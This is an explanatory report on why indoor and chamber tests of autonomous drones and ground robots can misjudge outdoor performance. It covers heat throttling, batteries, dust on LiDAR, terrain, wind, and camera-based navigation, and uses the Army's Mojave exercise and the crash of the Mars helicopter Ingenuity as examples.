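- **Human against machine:** the best autonomous drones met the best human pilots in a knockout that began with quarter-finals.

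The organisers gave every team the same model of drone, sensors, gates and track, and the building kept out rain and natural wind. Differences between the teams' results therefore came mainly from their software, though wear, repairs and luck also contributed. Comparisons between the teams therefore have good internal validity.

The comparison with people is weaker because the winner had to get through three knockout rounds, and a drone exactly as good as its opponents would win all three one time in eight. The result shows that the Delft drone could beat champions, but not how often it would.

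Press reports made the result look newer than it was. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, covered the win in October 2026, a year and a half after the race. In a later contest in the United States, a Czech team reached the top ten among thousands of entrants. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that every team again had the same drone, with one camera and no satellite navigation, laser scanner or human pilot. Identical hardware helps isolate the effect of the software wherever a race takes place.

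*On Your Own* lists three problems that remained unsolved even on prepared tracks: estimating position reliably at extreme speeds, racing safely among several people and machines, and transferring skills from simulation to real drones.

### What is possible and what usually happens

Few drones will work in a hall full of square gates. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that this kind of artificiality is often not a flaw in an experiment, because many experiments are not meant to predict everyday life. Some test whether something can happen at all, and others test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory.

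One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. The theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them predicted that the monkeys would prefer the wire mother. The result counted against that theory even though no wild monkey has ever faced such a choice.

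Indoor tests can also disprove general claims about machines. The drone's win in Abu Dhabi showed that a drone can beat a champion without outside tracking, however unusual the hall was. A failure can disprove a claim too. If a maker states that a drone tolerates any wind up to 8 metres per second, and it crashes when fans blow air at 6 metres per second, the statement is false unless the hall itself caused the crash.

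Buyers usually need to know how often a system will work in their own conditions, such as how often a fire service's drone will finish the job with ordinary crews in local weather. A single success doesn't show this, because the success rate could still be 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Even a high success rate indoors is weak evidence of this if most of the work takes place in conditions that the indoor test doesn't reproduce.

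NIST's assessments use expert operators, supplied by the developer, to measure a robot's best performance. NIST scores other operators as a percentage of the expert's rate. If the expert completes ten tasks in ten minutes and a firefighter completes five in the same time, the firefighter scores 50 per cent. A buyer can use these scores to adjust for the crew's skill, but the test lanes provide no similar adjustment for terrain such as a muddy hillside.

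Mook's argument is compatible with the fire service's view, since he accepts that an experiment meant to predict behaviour in a particular setting has to resemble that setting in the ways that matter. The quality of an indoor test therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. A racing win is strong evidence that a drone can fly fast using onboard sensing. A salesperson who cites the same win as evidence that a drone will inspect power lines reliably is making a claim that the race did not test.

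### Effects of the building

Halls also add conditions of their own, which can make a machine look worse or better than it would outdoors.

A drone hovers by pushing air down. For a one-kilogram drone with four propellers 12.7 centimetres across, standard rotor theory gives an air speed of about 9 metres per second through the propellers. Outdoors, most of that air drifts away. In a small closed room, it spreads over the floor, climbs the walls and returns to the drone as turbulence. Air from a wind wall can return in the same way, so the drone may meet gusts that the engineers did not program. Engineers can detect this by measuring the airflow at several points, and reduce it by using a larger room and letting the air settle between flights.

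Many drones use a magnetic compass to find their heading, and the steel in a building's frame and floor bends the magnetic field. In Britain the horizontal part of the Earth's field is about 20 microtesla. If nearby steel adds 5 microtesla at right angles to it, the compass will be wrong by about 14 degrees. A drone that flew 50 metres on that heading would end up 12 metres to one side. The error changes from place to place in the hall, so calibrating the compass at the take-off point does not remove it. A drone may fail indoors because of this distortion even if it would have no such trouble over an open field.

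Roofs and walls weaken or block signals from navigation satellites. A drone that relies on these signals outdoors needs another source of position indoors, so the test may leave out part of the software that users will depend on. Engineers sometimes send the drone motion-capture positions in the format of a satellite receiver, but unless they add realistic errors and delays, the drone gets better information than it would outdoors. They can also relay real signals from an antenna on the roof, but a receiver that picks up only the relayed signals calculates the roof antenna's position, wherever the drone is in the building.

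## Heat, cold and dust

A drone flying in a desert has no walls around it to recirculate its rotor wash, but it has to cope with sunlight, thin air and dust. Each of these causes failure through a series of physical steps, and a chamber test often reproduces only some of them.

### Hot processors

A processor turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. It warms up until heat escapes to the air as fast as the chip produces it. In the simplest model it settles at:

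chip temperature = air temperature + R × heat in watts

R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip warms for each watt. A bigger heat sink or a fan lowers it.

Near its temperature limit, a processor throttles, or runs more slowly to produce less heat. This delays every program on the chip. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 1 metre while its software takes 0.1 seconds to process an image, and 2.5 metres if the same work takes 0.25 seconds. The controller then steers using outdated information about its surroundings. Delay can also make steering unstable, as it did for one of the controllers that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

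In *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot's processor during two-minute missions in air from 20 to 55 °C. The chip produced up to 25 watts of heat, had a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt and began to throttle at 90 °C. At full load it therefore settled 50 °C above the air temperature and throttled if the air was hotter than 40 °C. The software ran a large object detector on every image, with a deadline so tight that the detector missed it for about half the images even on a cool chip. It missed the deadline for 60 per cent of images at 45 °C and 88 per cent at 55 °C. The longest period without an on-time detection was 12.5 seconds at 45 °C and 91 seconds at 55 °C.

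A real robot may be less blind than these gaps suggest, because the simulation discarded late results that a robot might still use. Roy and colleagues also chose values for a sealed box in the sun, a harsh case. The form of the model is better supported, since measured heating of a laptop chip matched it to within 1 °C.

Heating takes time, so a short test can miss it. With these values, a chip that starts at the air temperature of 45 °C follows this curve, where t is in seconds:

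chip temperature = 95 − 50 × e^(−t/30)

It reaches 90 °C after 69 seconds. A one-minute demonstration would end before the processor slowed down.

Measurements on real processors show the same effect at lower air temperatures. *Adapted Pepper* (2020) reports a stress test of a computer added to a humanoid robot. With only a passive heat sink, the computer's graphics chip reached 100 °C in eight minutes, while an active heat sink kept it stable. In *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference* (2020), a small computer processed pictures fastest in air at 22 °C and slowest at 36 °C, a difference of up to 27.7 per cent. Throttling also depends on the workload. Roy and colleagues cite a test in which a robot computer in an outdoor enclosure set to 40 °C throttled under an artificial maximum load, but not when it ran an ordinary object detector that drew about half the power.

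Some newer robot controllers come closer to the maximum load. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) singles out diffusion controllers, which refine each planned movement over many rounds of computation. This sustained computation heats the chip until it throttles, and the controller can then update its commands less often.

Software can limit its workload to keep a chip cool, but a rule tuned at one temperature may fail at another. Roy and colleagues simulated a cap on how often the robot could run its large detector. The cap they tuned for 45 °C prevented throttling at that temperature, yet the chip throttled for 16 per cent of the mission at 50 °C and 31 per cent at 55 °C. A rule based on forecasts of the chip's temperature five seconds ahead avoided throttling throughout, but it used smaller, less accurate detectors more often and required measurements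 of the chip's heating properties.

### How a drone can pass in a chamber and fail in the sun

As an illustration, suppose a drone's processor must stay below 95 °C, produces 15 watts of heat and warms by 2.5 °C above the surrounding air per watt. In a chamber at 43 °C, it settles at 43 + 2.5 × 15 = 80.5 °C and passes easily.

Outdoors the air is also at 43 °C, but the casing absorbs 8 watts of sunlight, about as much as a dark surface 10 centimetres square would under a high sun. The chip now settles at 43 + 2.5 × 23 = 100.5 °C and fails. The sunlight heats the chip as much as a 20-degree rise in air temperature would.

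| Condition | Air (°C) | Heat (W) | R (°C per W) | Chip (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | 43 | 15 | 2.5 | 80.5 | Pass |
| Desert sun | 43 | 23 | 2.5 | 100.5 | Fail |
| Sun on a milder day | 30 | 23 | 2.5 | 87.5 | Pass |
| Shade, with dust in the cooling vents | 43 | 15 | 3.5 | 95.5 | Fail |
| Desert sun, with better cooling | 43 | 23 | 1.5 | 77.5 | Pass |

Sunlight lands on the casing rather than the chip, so a watt of sunlight would usually warm the chip somewhat less than a watt from the processor does. The calculation ignores this difference.

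The chip might throttle rather than shut down. At 60 per cent of its power, it would produce 9 watts of heat and settle at 85.5 °C in the sun. The drone would keep flying with slower perception, which is harder to notice than a shutdown.

### Batteries

Heat interferes with charging more than with flying. Charging a hot lithium-ion battery speeds up chemical reactions that shorten its life and can, in bad cases, start a fire. Many battery packs and chargers therefore block charging above about 45 °C.

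Suppose a battery ends each flight 17 degrees warmer than the air. On a 20 °C day it is at 37 °C and can charge at once. On a 43 °C day it is at 60 °C and must cool to 45 °C, only two degrees above the air temperature, before charging. If the temperature difference between the battery and the air falls by 63 per cent every 20 minutes, the wait is about 43 minutes. If the air is above 45 °C, the battery cannot start charging unless someone cools it. A test that begins with a full battery and ends at landing would not reveal these charging delays.

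Cold causes a different failure. The liquid inside the battery becomes more viscous and the reactions slow down, so the battery's internal resistance rises. The voltage it delivers is:

delivered voltage = resting voltage − current × internal resistance

For example, a cell with a resting voltage of 3.7 volts and a resistance of 0.01 ohms delivers 3.5 volts at a current of 20 amperes. If cold raises the resistance to 0.04 ohms, the cell delivers 2.9 volts, and a drone that cuts out at 3.0 volts will stop with charge still in the battery. Hard climbs draw the most current, so this is most likely to happen during them. An autonomous drone that estimates its remaining range from warm-weather data may plan a return flight it cannot finish.

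Batteries warm up as they discharge, so the risk from cold is highest just after take-off. A drone kept in a heated vehicle may fly normally on a day when it would not if it had been left outside overnight. Charging below freezing can also deposit metallic lithium inside the cell and permanently damage it.

### Thin air

Hot air is less dense than cold air, so propellers have to work harder to hold a drone up. The minimum power for hovering is:

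P = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

Here T is the thrust, which equals the drone's weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area that the propellers sweep. At the same pressure, air at 43 °C is about 9 per cent less dense than at 15 °C, so the drone needs about 5 per cent more power. A one-kilogram drone with four 12.7-centimetre propellers would need 91 watts instead of 87, not counting losses in the motors and blades. A 30-minute flight would last under 29 minutes.

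Hot air has a small effect on hover power compared with added weight or altitude. Adding 20 per cent to the drone's weight raises hover power by 31 per cent. Fort Irwin, the Army training area in the Mojave, has a peak of about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres), where low pressure adds roughly 10 per cent. Thin air alone is therefore unlikely to ground a drone in good condition on a hot day, but it leaves less spare thrust for gusts and climbs, and the extra power further heats the motors and battery.

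Hovering in air at −20 °C takes about 6 per cent less power than at 15 °C, though a cold battery can lose more usable energy than this saves.

### Warm ground and thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms a picture from the heat radiation objects emit. It shows a person clearly only if they differ in temperature from the ground behind them. If both are ideal emitters, a person whose outer surface is at 35 °C gives off about 120 watts per square metre more than ground at 15 °C. When the sun warms the ground to 33 °C, the difference falls to 13 watts per square metre. At 60 °C, the ground gives off more than the person, who appears as a cool shape on a hot background.

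In thermal images, the contrast between a person and the ground almost disappears twice on a sunny day, once as the ground warms past the person's temperature and again as it cools back below it. A detector trained only on night-time images may rely on people being brighter than their surroundings and miss them at noon. A climatic chamber is unlikely to reveal this fault because it tends to bring everything inside to the same temperature.

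### Dust

Dust affects sensors by settling on them and by filling the air in front of them. People can easily clean a dusty sensor. During the Mojave exercise, a soldier about to fly a drone had a sergeant wipe "moon dust" off its lens, DefenseScoop reports. An autonomous drone working far from people has to work despite the dust on its lens or detect that its images have got worse.

A thin film over a LiDAR's opening can impair it more than fine dust in the air. A LiDAR is a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely operated wheelchair, compared the two conditions over 2,025 scans. The share of usable measurements fell to 92.6 per cent of its clear-air level in fine dust and to 76.6 per cent with the film. The targets were a metre away or less, so dust would probably matter more at the distances a vehicle needs.

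The share of usable measurements also does not account for false ones. In the experiments in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), a dust cloud six metres from the scanner produced echoes, while the car and truck used as targets returned fewer and weaker ones. The cloud's echoes were stronger when it was nearer. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes the same problem at construction sites, where wheels, dumping and engine exhaust raised dust. If the scanner kept only the strongest echo from each pulse, nearby dust dominated the scan.

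*Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) shows how this error can spread from sensing to planning and movement. In a tunnel, the vehicle's LiDAR picked up dust, and its planner treated the dust as a wall. The vehicle tried to avoid the wall, but the dust always stayed the same distance ahead. Every component worked as designed, and the fault was the assumption that anything that returns an echo is solid. Unlike most of the failures in the Mojave, this was a failure of autonomy. A bench test of the scanner would not have exposed it, because the false wall mattered only when the vehicle planned and moved.

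A human supervisor may not notice particles that interfere with a robot's LiDAR. *ShotcreteDepth* (2026), which recorded robots' sensor data while workers sprayed concrete, reports that particles that showed up in the LiDAR data were mostly invisible to the camera and to human eyes. At worst, the particles blinded the LiDAR entirely.

*UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) warns that in confined spaces, air from a drone's propellers lifts dust and walls send it back towards the sensors. Its drones, built for underground search and rescue, discarded weak echoes from close by, since dust reflects less light than most solid surfaces. Such filters need care because they can also discard weak echoes from dark or wet obstacles.

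The Mars helicopter Ingenuity avoided the problem by navigating without its camera near the ground. It took off and landed using only its inertial sensor, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025). This works only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by about 0.2 metres after three seconds and 2.5 metres after ten.

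### Overheating at Fort Irwin

The Mojave exercise was Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army technology trial that ran at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). Borgeson (2026) writes in *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* that about 10,000 people took part and tried more than 90 technologies, formations and concepts.

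Reports of the heat differ. Shortly before the exercise began, the general in charge mentioned 106 °F (41 °C) in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). According to 凤凰网's summary, The Wall Street Journal's October report put the air temperature at close to 43 °C. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* cites a peak of 50.5 °C from The Telegraph but doesn't say where or how it was measured. A thermometer in the sun or near the ground reads higher than one in shade, which may explain part of the gap.

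The best-documented drone failure involved the Bolt-M, a small armed drone made by Anduril. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett told DefenseScoop that he had to keep it moving while he searched for targets, because "the longer you keep it around in the air, it's gonna overheat". Moving may have helped because forward flight pushes more air past the electronics and, at moderate speeds, takes less power than hovering. The published accounts do not identify the component that overheated, which could have been the processor, motors, battery or radio.

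The Wall Street Journal reported trouble with other equipment too, including servers that overheated and batteries that ran flat and would not recharge. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), another summary of American press reports, adds that batteries failed. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that some Starlink satellite terminals became so hot that they carried less data, and that soldiers cooled them with wet T-shirts. The method is physically sound, since 100 grams of water evaporating over an hour absorbs heat at an average rate of about 67 watts.

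Soldiers also flew drones for only half their maximum endurance, 凤凰网 reports. They were saving batteries, trying not to lose drones and sharing the airspace with other aircraft, so the figure does not measure the effect of heat.

Anduril acknowledged that the Bolt-M had overheated, and said that it had previously tested the drone in both heat and cold. It told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. The founder of another company, Theiss, responded to a different complaint, about a long wait for batteries and a slow take-off, by saying that the drone was more than three years old and its batteries might have deteriorated. Lost links and untrained operators also caused delays at the exercise, so heat does not account for every grounded drone.

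Anduril's two statements could both be true, because a drone can pass a test in hot air and still overheat in the sun, or pass a short flight test and overheat in a long hover. The company's reported comments include no test temperatures or references to sunlight, so they neither support nor rule out either explanation.

The Army had anticipated the heat. The division had tried the command network in May in rugged, dry country in Colorado, where it was much cooler, and officials told Breaking Defense before the July event that they expected to learn where the equipment needed better housing or cooling. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, as saying after the event that some technology fell short in its "ability just to handle the heat".

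Tolerating such shortcomings can save money. Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense that the Army should look for simple remedies before it spends "quadruple the cost" on specially built equipment. A wet T-shirt is much cheaper than a new terminal, but a soldier has to be there to apply it, so it can't help a drone that works alone for hours.

The drones that overheated used very little autonomy, since soldiers flew them without full autonomy or AI assistance, according to 凤凰网. More autonomous machines took part elsewhere in the exercise, including 20-tonne driverless trucks and a self-flying Cessna, but Hürriyet Daily News does not report how heat affected either.

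Anduril gave soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do when the Bolt-M overheated. An autonomous version would need software to follow those instructions and temperature sensors in the right places.

### Machines that coped, and trials elsewhere

Heat did not stop every drone in the Mojave. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott told DefenseScoop that the Perimeter 8, a larger drone with water cooling, worked by day and by night. Water carries heat to a bigger surface, which lowers the thermal resistance. The Perimeter 8 also has an engine that generates electricity, so it depends less on recharging batteries in hot air. Scott's remark includes no flight counts or temperatures. The drone also differs from the Bolt-M in size, power source and cooling, so comparing the two cannot show how much the water contributed.

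A battery-powered drone also did well at Edwards Air Force Base, elsewhere in the Mojave, less than a week before the exercise. Grant (2026) reports in *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight* that it flew for 8 hours and 41 minutes, covered about 300 miles (480 kilometres) and beat the previous endurance record by 50 minutes. This shows that desert heat does not by itself prevent long battery-powered flights.

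The Edwards flight is weak evidence, however, that the Bolt-M should have coped with the heat. The Edwards drone averaged about 55 km/h, so it had a steady flow of cooling air, whereas the Bolt-M had to hover and search. The Edwards drone's endurance also suggests that wings carried most of its weight, which takes far less power than hovering. Grant does not give the air temperature, and a team trying for a record can choose when and where to fly.

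Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific* summarises Command Sergeant Major Shaun Curry's account of drones that had worked elsewhere but failed in Hawaii. He said it was "100 degrees outside" (38 °C) with a lot of salt water in the air. The state's official record high is 100 °F, so Curry may have been rounding up or describing the heat in the sun. The air was probably cooler than at Fort Irwin, so heat alone is a less convincing explanation. Salty moisture conducts electricity, corrodes connectors and can leave a film on lenses. Curry named no models and gave no failure rates. Developers working beside the soldiers delivered improved versions, but this does not show which factor caused the failures.

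Heat can also damage parts that an electronics test would not cover. An Army general told Breaking Defense (2020) that tyres on parked Gray Eagle drones burst during that year's Project Convergence at Yuma, Arizona.

Albon (2025), in *Jammed and confused*, reports that jamming caused the failures in a drone trial held in Alaska in the last weeks of June. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how batteries behave at −30 °C. To learn that, testers would need a winter trial in which they also recorded the battery's temperature, since a battery just out of a heated tent may still be warm.

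### What MIL-STD-810 covers

MIL-STD-810, the US military's standard for environmental testing, is a catalogue of laboratory methods. Engineers are supposed to choose the methods and severity that suit the product's intended use. Manufacturers often advertise that a product meets the standard, but this means little unless they also state which methods they chose, at what levels, and whether the equipment was running during the tests.

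| Method | What testers do | What this method alone leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | Lower the chamber's air pressure to match an altitude | Sunlight and dust |
| High temperature | Store or run equipment in hot air | Direct heating by the sun |
| Low temperature | Store, run or handle equipment in cold air | Ice and the demands of flight |
| Solar radiation | Shine lamps of up to 1,120 watts per square metre while the air temperature follows a daily cycle | Dust and salt |
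| Humidity | Cycle equipment through warm, damp air | Salt and sunlight |
| Salt fog | Spray salt solution, then let the equipment dry | Strong sunlight and years of exposure |
| Sand and dust | Blow particles at the equipment, partly in hot air | Sunlight and dust that the machine itself raises |
| Combined environments | Vary temperature, humidity, vibration and altitude together | Sunlight, dust and salt |

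The drone in the example would pass the high-temperature method at 43 °C and fail the solar method. If its maker ran only the high-temperature method, it could truthfully say that it had tested the drone in heat under MIL-STD-810. In the comments that 凤凰网 and DefenseScoop report, Anduril does not say whether it used this standard.

None of the methods in the table combines hot air, full sun, dusty vents and a long hover, although all four raise the temperature of the same chip. Hawaii's mix of sun, humidity and salt is also split across several methods. Engineers can run the methods one after another on the same drone, so that the heat test starts with dust already in the vents, or design a combined test. They cannot test every combination, because five factors at three levels each make 243, before any repeats. They can use physical reasoning to shorten the list, because factors that heat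 the same component need a joint test more urgently than factors that affect unrelated parts.

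## Terrain, wind and changing appearance

None of the MIL-STD-810 methods in the table above tests a machine on loose sand, in a ditch or on a hillside, and most halls don't have such terrain either. Software developed on a flat, dry floor may therefore depend on assumptions that fail outdoors, such as that the wheels will grip or that the ground has enough detail for a camera to track. Hills also block radio signals, but even a machine that needs no radio link has to cope with terrain and wind.

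### Soft ground

On a hall floor, a wheel rolls almost without slipping, so a robot can measure how far it has gone by counting the turns of its wheels. On sand or mud, the soil gives way under the tread and the wheel turns further than the vehicle moves. Engineers express this as:

slip = 1 − actual speed / (wheel radius × rotation rate)

If the wheels turn fast enough to move a vehicle at 2 metres per second but it moves at 1.4, the slip is 30 per cent. At that slip, a robot that measured distance only by counting wheel turns would record 100 metres after driving 70.

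Wheels also sink until the soil beneath them is compact enough to carry the load. A sunken wheel has to push soil out of its way, which takes more torque, and more torque causes more slip. A slipping wheel digs itself deeper. A speed controller that opens the throttle when the vehicle slows works well on a hard floor but can bury the vehicle in sand.

### Obstacles that sensors misread

One simple way to find obstacles with a LiDAR is to divide the ground into squares and compare the highest and lowest points in each. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues used this method in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, a joint study by Mississippi State University and the US Army. Their software marked a square half a metre wide as an obstacle if the heights in it differed by more than half a metre, and treated every other square as free.

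A rule that treats anything above a set height as an obstacle works for boxes on a floor. In a field, the software can mistake grass 60 centimetres tall for a wall, although the vehicle could drive through it. Raising the height threshold would let the vehicle cross the grass, but the software would then also ignore a 60-centimetre rock hidden there.

A laser pulse that hits still water at a shallow angle reflects away from the scanner, so a pond may produce no points and count as free ground. If the pulse bounces off the water onto a tree and returns the same way, the scanner records a point far below the surface, as if the pond were a deep pit.

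Ditches are hard to detect because the near edge hides most of the hole. The depth of the far wall that a scanner can reach is:

visible depth = scanner height × ditch width / distance to the ditch

The scanner on the study's real vehicle sat 0.75 metres above the ground. From 10 metres away, it would reach only the top 7.5 centimetres of the far wall of a ditch one metre wide. It would not reach half a metre down the wall until the vehicle was 1.5 metres from the edge. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle would cover that distance in 0.3 seconds. A scanner on the roof, at 1.8 metres, would reach the same depth from 3.6 metres away.

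### Rain, dust and soft soil

Carruth and colleagues wanted to know which part of the software each outdoor condition affects. They did most of the work in simulation because they could not repeat the same rain or dust outdoors, and because a simulator provides the true position of everything.

In the first 3,000 simulated runs, a small off-road vehicle had to drive around a concrete barrier at 10 metres per second. The researchers varied the rain, the dust in front of the barrier and the size of the sensor errors, and kept the planning and control software the same. The vehicle failed in 6.5 per cent of all runs, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those without added sensor errors.

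Rain degraded perception. All three perception systems failed more often as it grew heavier, and the one that used a pair of cameras suffered most. Two cameras measure distance from the shift of an object between their pictures, and a small error in that shift matters more for distant objects:

distance error = pixel size × distance² / (focal length × spacing of the cameras)

With the study's cameras, an error of one pixel throws off the estimated distance by about 6 centimetres at 10 metres and by a metre at 40 metres. Dust also affects perception by producing false echoes.

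Errors in one part of the software were poor predictors of whether the vehicle would fail. Errors in the scanner's points were only weakly related to errors in the map, while errors in the vehicle's estimated position clearly distorted it. A bench measurement of a scanner in rain therefore does little to predict how often the vehicle will hit something.

The next 32,400 simulated runs compared three planners at six speeds, on two surfaces, with boxes of nine widths. Two of the planners hit a wide box more often at low speed than at high speed. The box stood in the middle of the lane, so the routes to its left and right were equally good, and these planners sometimes settled on one too late. The third planner avoided this problem because its formula penalised changing sides. Soft soil affected neither the speed nor the failure rate in these simulations.

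Simulated weather can make a LiDAR look better than it is. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with commercial game engines, which model airborne particles poorly. Carruth and colleagues used a simulator with its own physical models of rain and dust, but they could not check those results with a real vehicle.

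The researchers checked the driving in 200 real runs on a packed gravel road. The vehicle failed 12 times, but never in the matching simulations. The researchers attribute most of the real failures to localisation, the part of the software that estimates where the vehicle is and which way it points. Two satellite receivers supplied the vehicle's heading, and they sometimes started up with the wrong one. The vehicle then left the road towards a ditch, and a safety operator stopped it. The researchers classify only ten of the failures: five departures from the road, four collisions and one unexplained stop. The simulator did not include the start-up fault, so it could not have predicted the departures.

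Each run was 150 to 200 metres long, so the vehicle failed about once every 2.5 to 3.3 kilometres. Developers often report distance per failure or per human intervention, but the figure depends on how they divide the driving into runs. A start-up fault can occur only once per start, so the same vehicle would have gone farther between failures on a few long drives.

The team tested soft soil in a recently tilled rice field after heavy rain. They completed 50 runs at 5 metres per second but only four at higher speeds before the field dried out. The soil made the vehicle harder to control. It used more throttle but still fell short of the speed its software commanded, and at the highest setting it alternated between hard acceleration and standing still. It picked up as much as 45 kilograms of mud. The simulator, which had no ruts or mud, predicted higher speeds.

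The vehicle hit nothing in the field, but this is weak evidence that soft soil is harmless. Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, and on gravel the vehicle had failed only once in 50 runs at that speed. The field runs were also not independent, because early runs left ruts 8 to 15 centimetres deep that steered the vehicle's wheels along the same path around the box in later runs.

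### Wind near slopes

Air near the ground follows the terrain, so a wind within an aircraft's design limits over flat ground could exceed them on a hillside. In *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, Grip, Lam and colleagues give the limits for Ingenuity, the Mars helicopter, as 9 metres per second for horizontal wind and 2 for vertical wind. A wind of 9 metres per second blowing up a 15-degree slope rises at 9 × sin 15°, or 2.3 metres per second, which is above the vertical limit.

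Air flowing over a steep ridge often separates from the surface on the downwind side and rolls into a horizontal eddy, so the wind near the ground blows back towards the ridge. A drone that flies downwind over the crest can pass from rising air into sinking air within seconds, and its tailwind may become a headwind. If the air sinks at 3 metres per second, a drone that can climb at only 3 metres per second cannot gain height. Gusts make this worse because the force of air on a body grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so a gust that doubles the airspeed roughly quadruples the force.

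Engineers can reproduce some of these wind conditions indoors. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) placed about 900 small fans in a chamber with air as thin as that on Mars, and tilted the helicopter in front of them so that the air met its rotors from above or below as well as from the side. The test measured how the helicopter responds to a steady slanting wind, but not how it responds to the abrupt change in wind at a ridge.

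### Estimating motion from pictures

Mars has no satellite navigation, so Ingenuity estimated its speed partly from how the ground moved in pictures from a downward-facing camera. Many drones on Earth do the same where satellite signals are weak.

The software first looks for features, which are small patches that differ from their surroundings in every direction, such as the corner of a stone. Ingenuity's software divided the picture into nine tiles and kept up to 28 high-contrast features in each, so that they did not bunch together.

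It then finds each feature again in a later picture. It takes a small square of pixels around the feature and searches for the displacement d that makes the two pictures agree best:

mismatch(d) = sum over the square of (later brightness at x + d − earlier brightness at x)²

The gyroscopes supply a first guess, since tilting the camera also shifts the picture. The software then discards matches that do not fit the movement of the rest.

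The last step converts pixels into speed:

speed = pixels moved × height / (focal length in pixels × time between pictures)

If a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels flies 10 metres above the ground and a feature moves 15 pixels across the image in a quarter of a second, the camera's speed is 15 × 10 / (400 × 0.25) = 1.5 metres per second. A tilt of one degree would shift the image by another 7 pixels, so the software has to account for rotation. Ingenuity combined feature matches with its inertial readings in a Kalman filter, as the Delft racing drone did.

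The calculation needs an accurate time for each picture. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how Ingenuity lost one picture on its sixth flight, which gave every later picture the wrong time. The helicopter rocked by more than 20 degrees as it corrected for errors that did not exist. It still landed safely, about 5 metres from its target, because the designers had left a margin for such errors and because the software stopped using the camera just before touchdown.

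The calculation also needs the height. Ingenuity measured this with a laser pointed at the ground, and its software treated all the features as lying on one flat surface. Stechschulte (2021) explains in *How Ingenuity Helicopter performs state estimation and localization* that this assumption saved computing power, because the software did not have to work out the position of every feature. The assumption causes errors on uneven ground. If the features are 12 metres below the camera and the software uses a height of 10 metres, its speed estimate is 17 per cent too low.

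Smooth sand causes a more serious failure. Over pebbles, the mismatch has a sharp minimum at the true displacement. Over bare sand, nearly every displacement fits about equally well, so camera noise can determine which one fits best. A long, straight ripple reveals movement across its crest but not along it.

When the software has too few matches, it must rely on the inertial sensor, whose small errors accumulate. An acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a speed error of 0.6 metres per second after 12 seconds. False matches can do more damage than missing ones because the filter treats them as measurements.

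Engineers knew about this weakness before Ingenuity flew. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) warns that large sand dunes on Mars can make a rover's visual motion estimates fail completely. A rover can turn its camera towards rockier ground, but Ingenuity's navigation camera always pointed down.

### Low sun and shadows

The ground can also change appearance while nothing on it moves. A rock 20 centimetres high casts a shadow about 12 centimetres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and 113 centimetres long when it is 10 degrees above. Shadow edges have strong contrast, so the software may use them as features.

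This does little harm when the two pictures are taken a fraction of a second apart, but it matters when a machine compares its view with a stored map. Shadows that are short on a midday map are long in an evening picture. *MARTIAN* (2026), which presents a tool for rendering artificial aerial pictures of Mars, notes that landers rely on orbital maps made from pictures taken only at certain times of day.

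A machine's own shadow is a separate problem because it moves with the machine. If the software tracked only the shadow, it would estimate a speed of zero. According to the lecture notes *Case Study* (2025), the landing system of an earlier pair of Mars rovers masked the parachute's shadow for this reason. Ingenuity's software could usually reject the helicopter's shadow because most other features moved differently. This works less well over bare sand, where the shadow may have the sharpest edges in the picture. NASA's published findings do not name the shadow as a cause of Ingenuity's crash.

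Low sun can also help, because it makes shallow ripples cast shadows that the camera can track. But a camera facing the sun may record only glare. Testers in a hall with fixed lamps would see none of these effects unless they moved the lamps.

### The crash of Ingenuity

Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation software could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

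Photographs taken after the flight indicate that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity was moving sideways fast when it landed. Investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped abruptly, which overloaded and snapped all four rotor blades.

| | Design | Final flights |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Pebbly, with many features | Sand with few features |
| Shape of the ground | Nearly flat, with height changes of about 10 per cent of the flight height | Steep ripples |
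| Flight height | 5 m | 12 m |
| Sideways speed at landing | At most 0.5 m/s | About 2.5 m/s on Flight 71; high on Flight 72 |
| Number of flights | Up to 5 | 72 |

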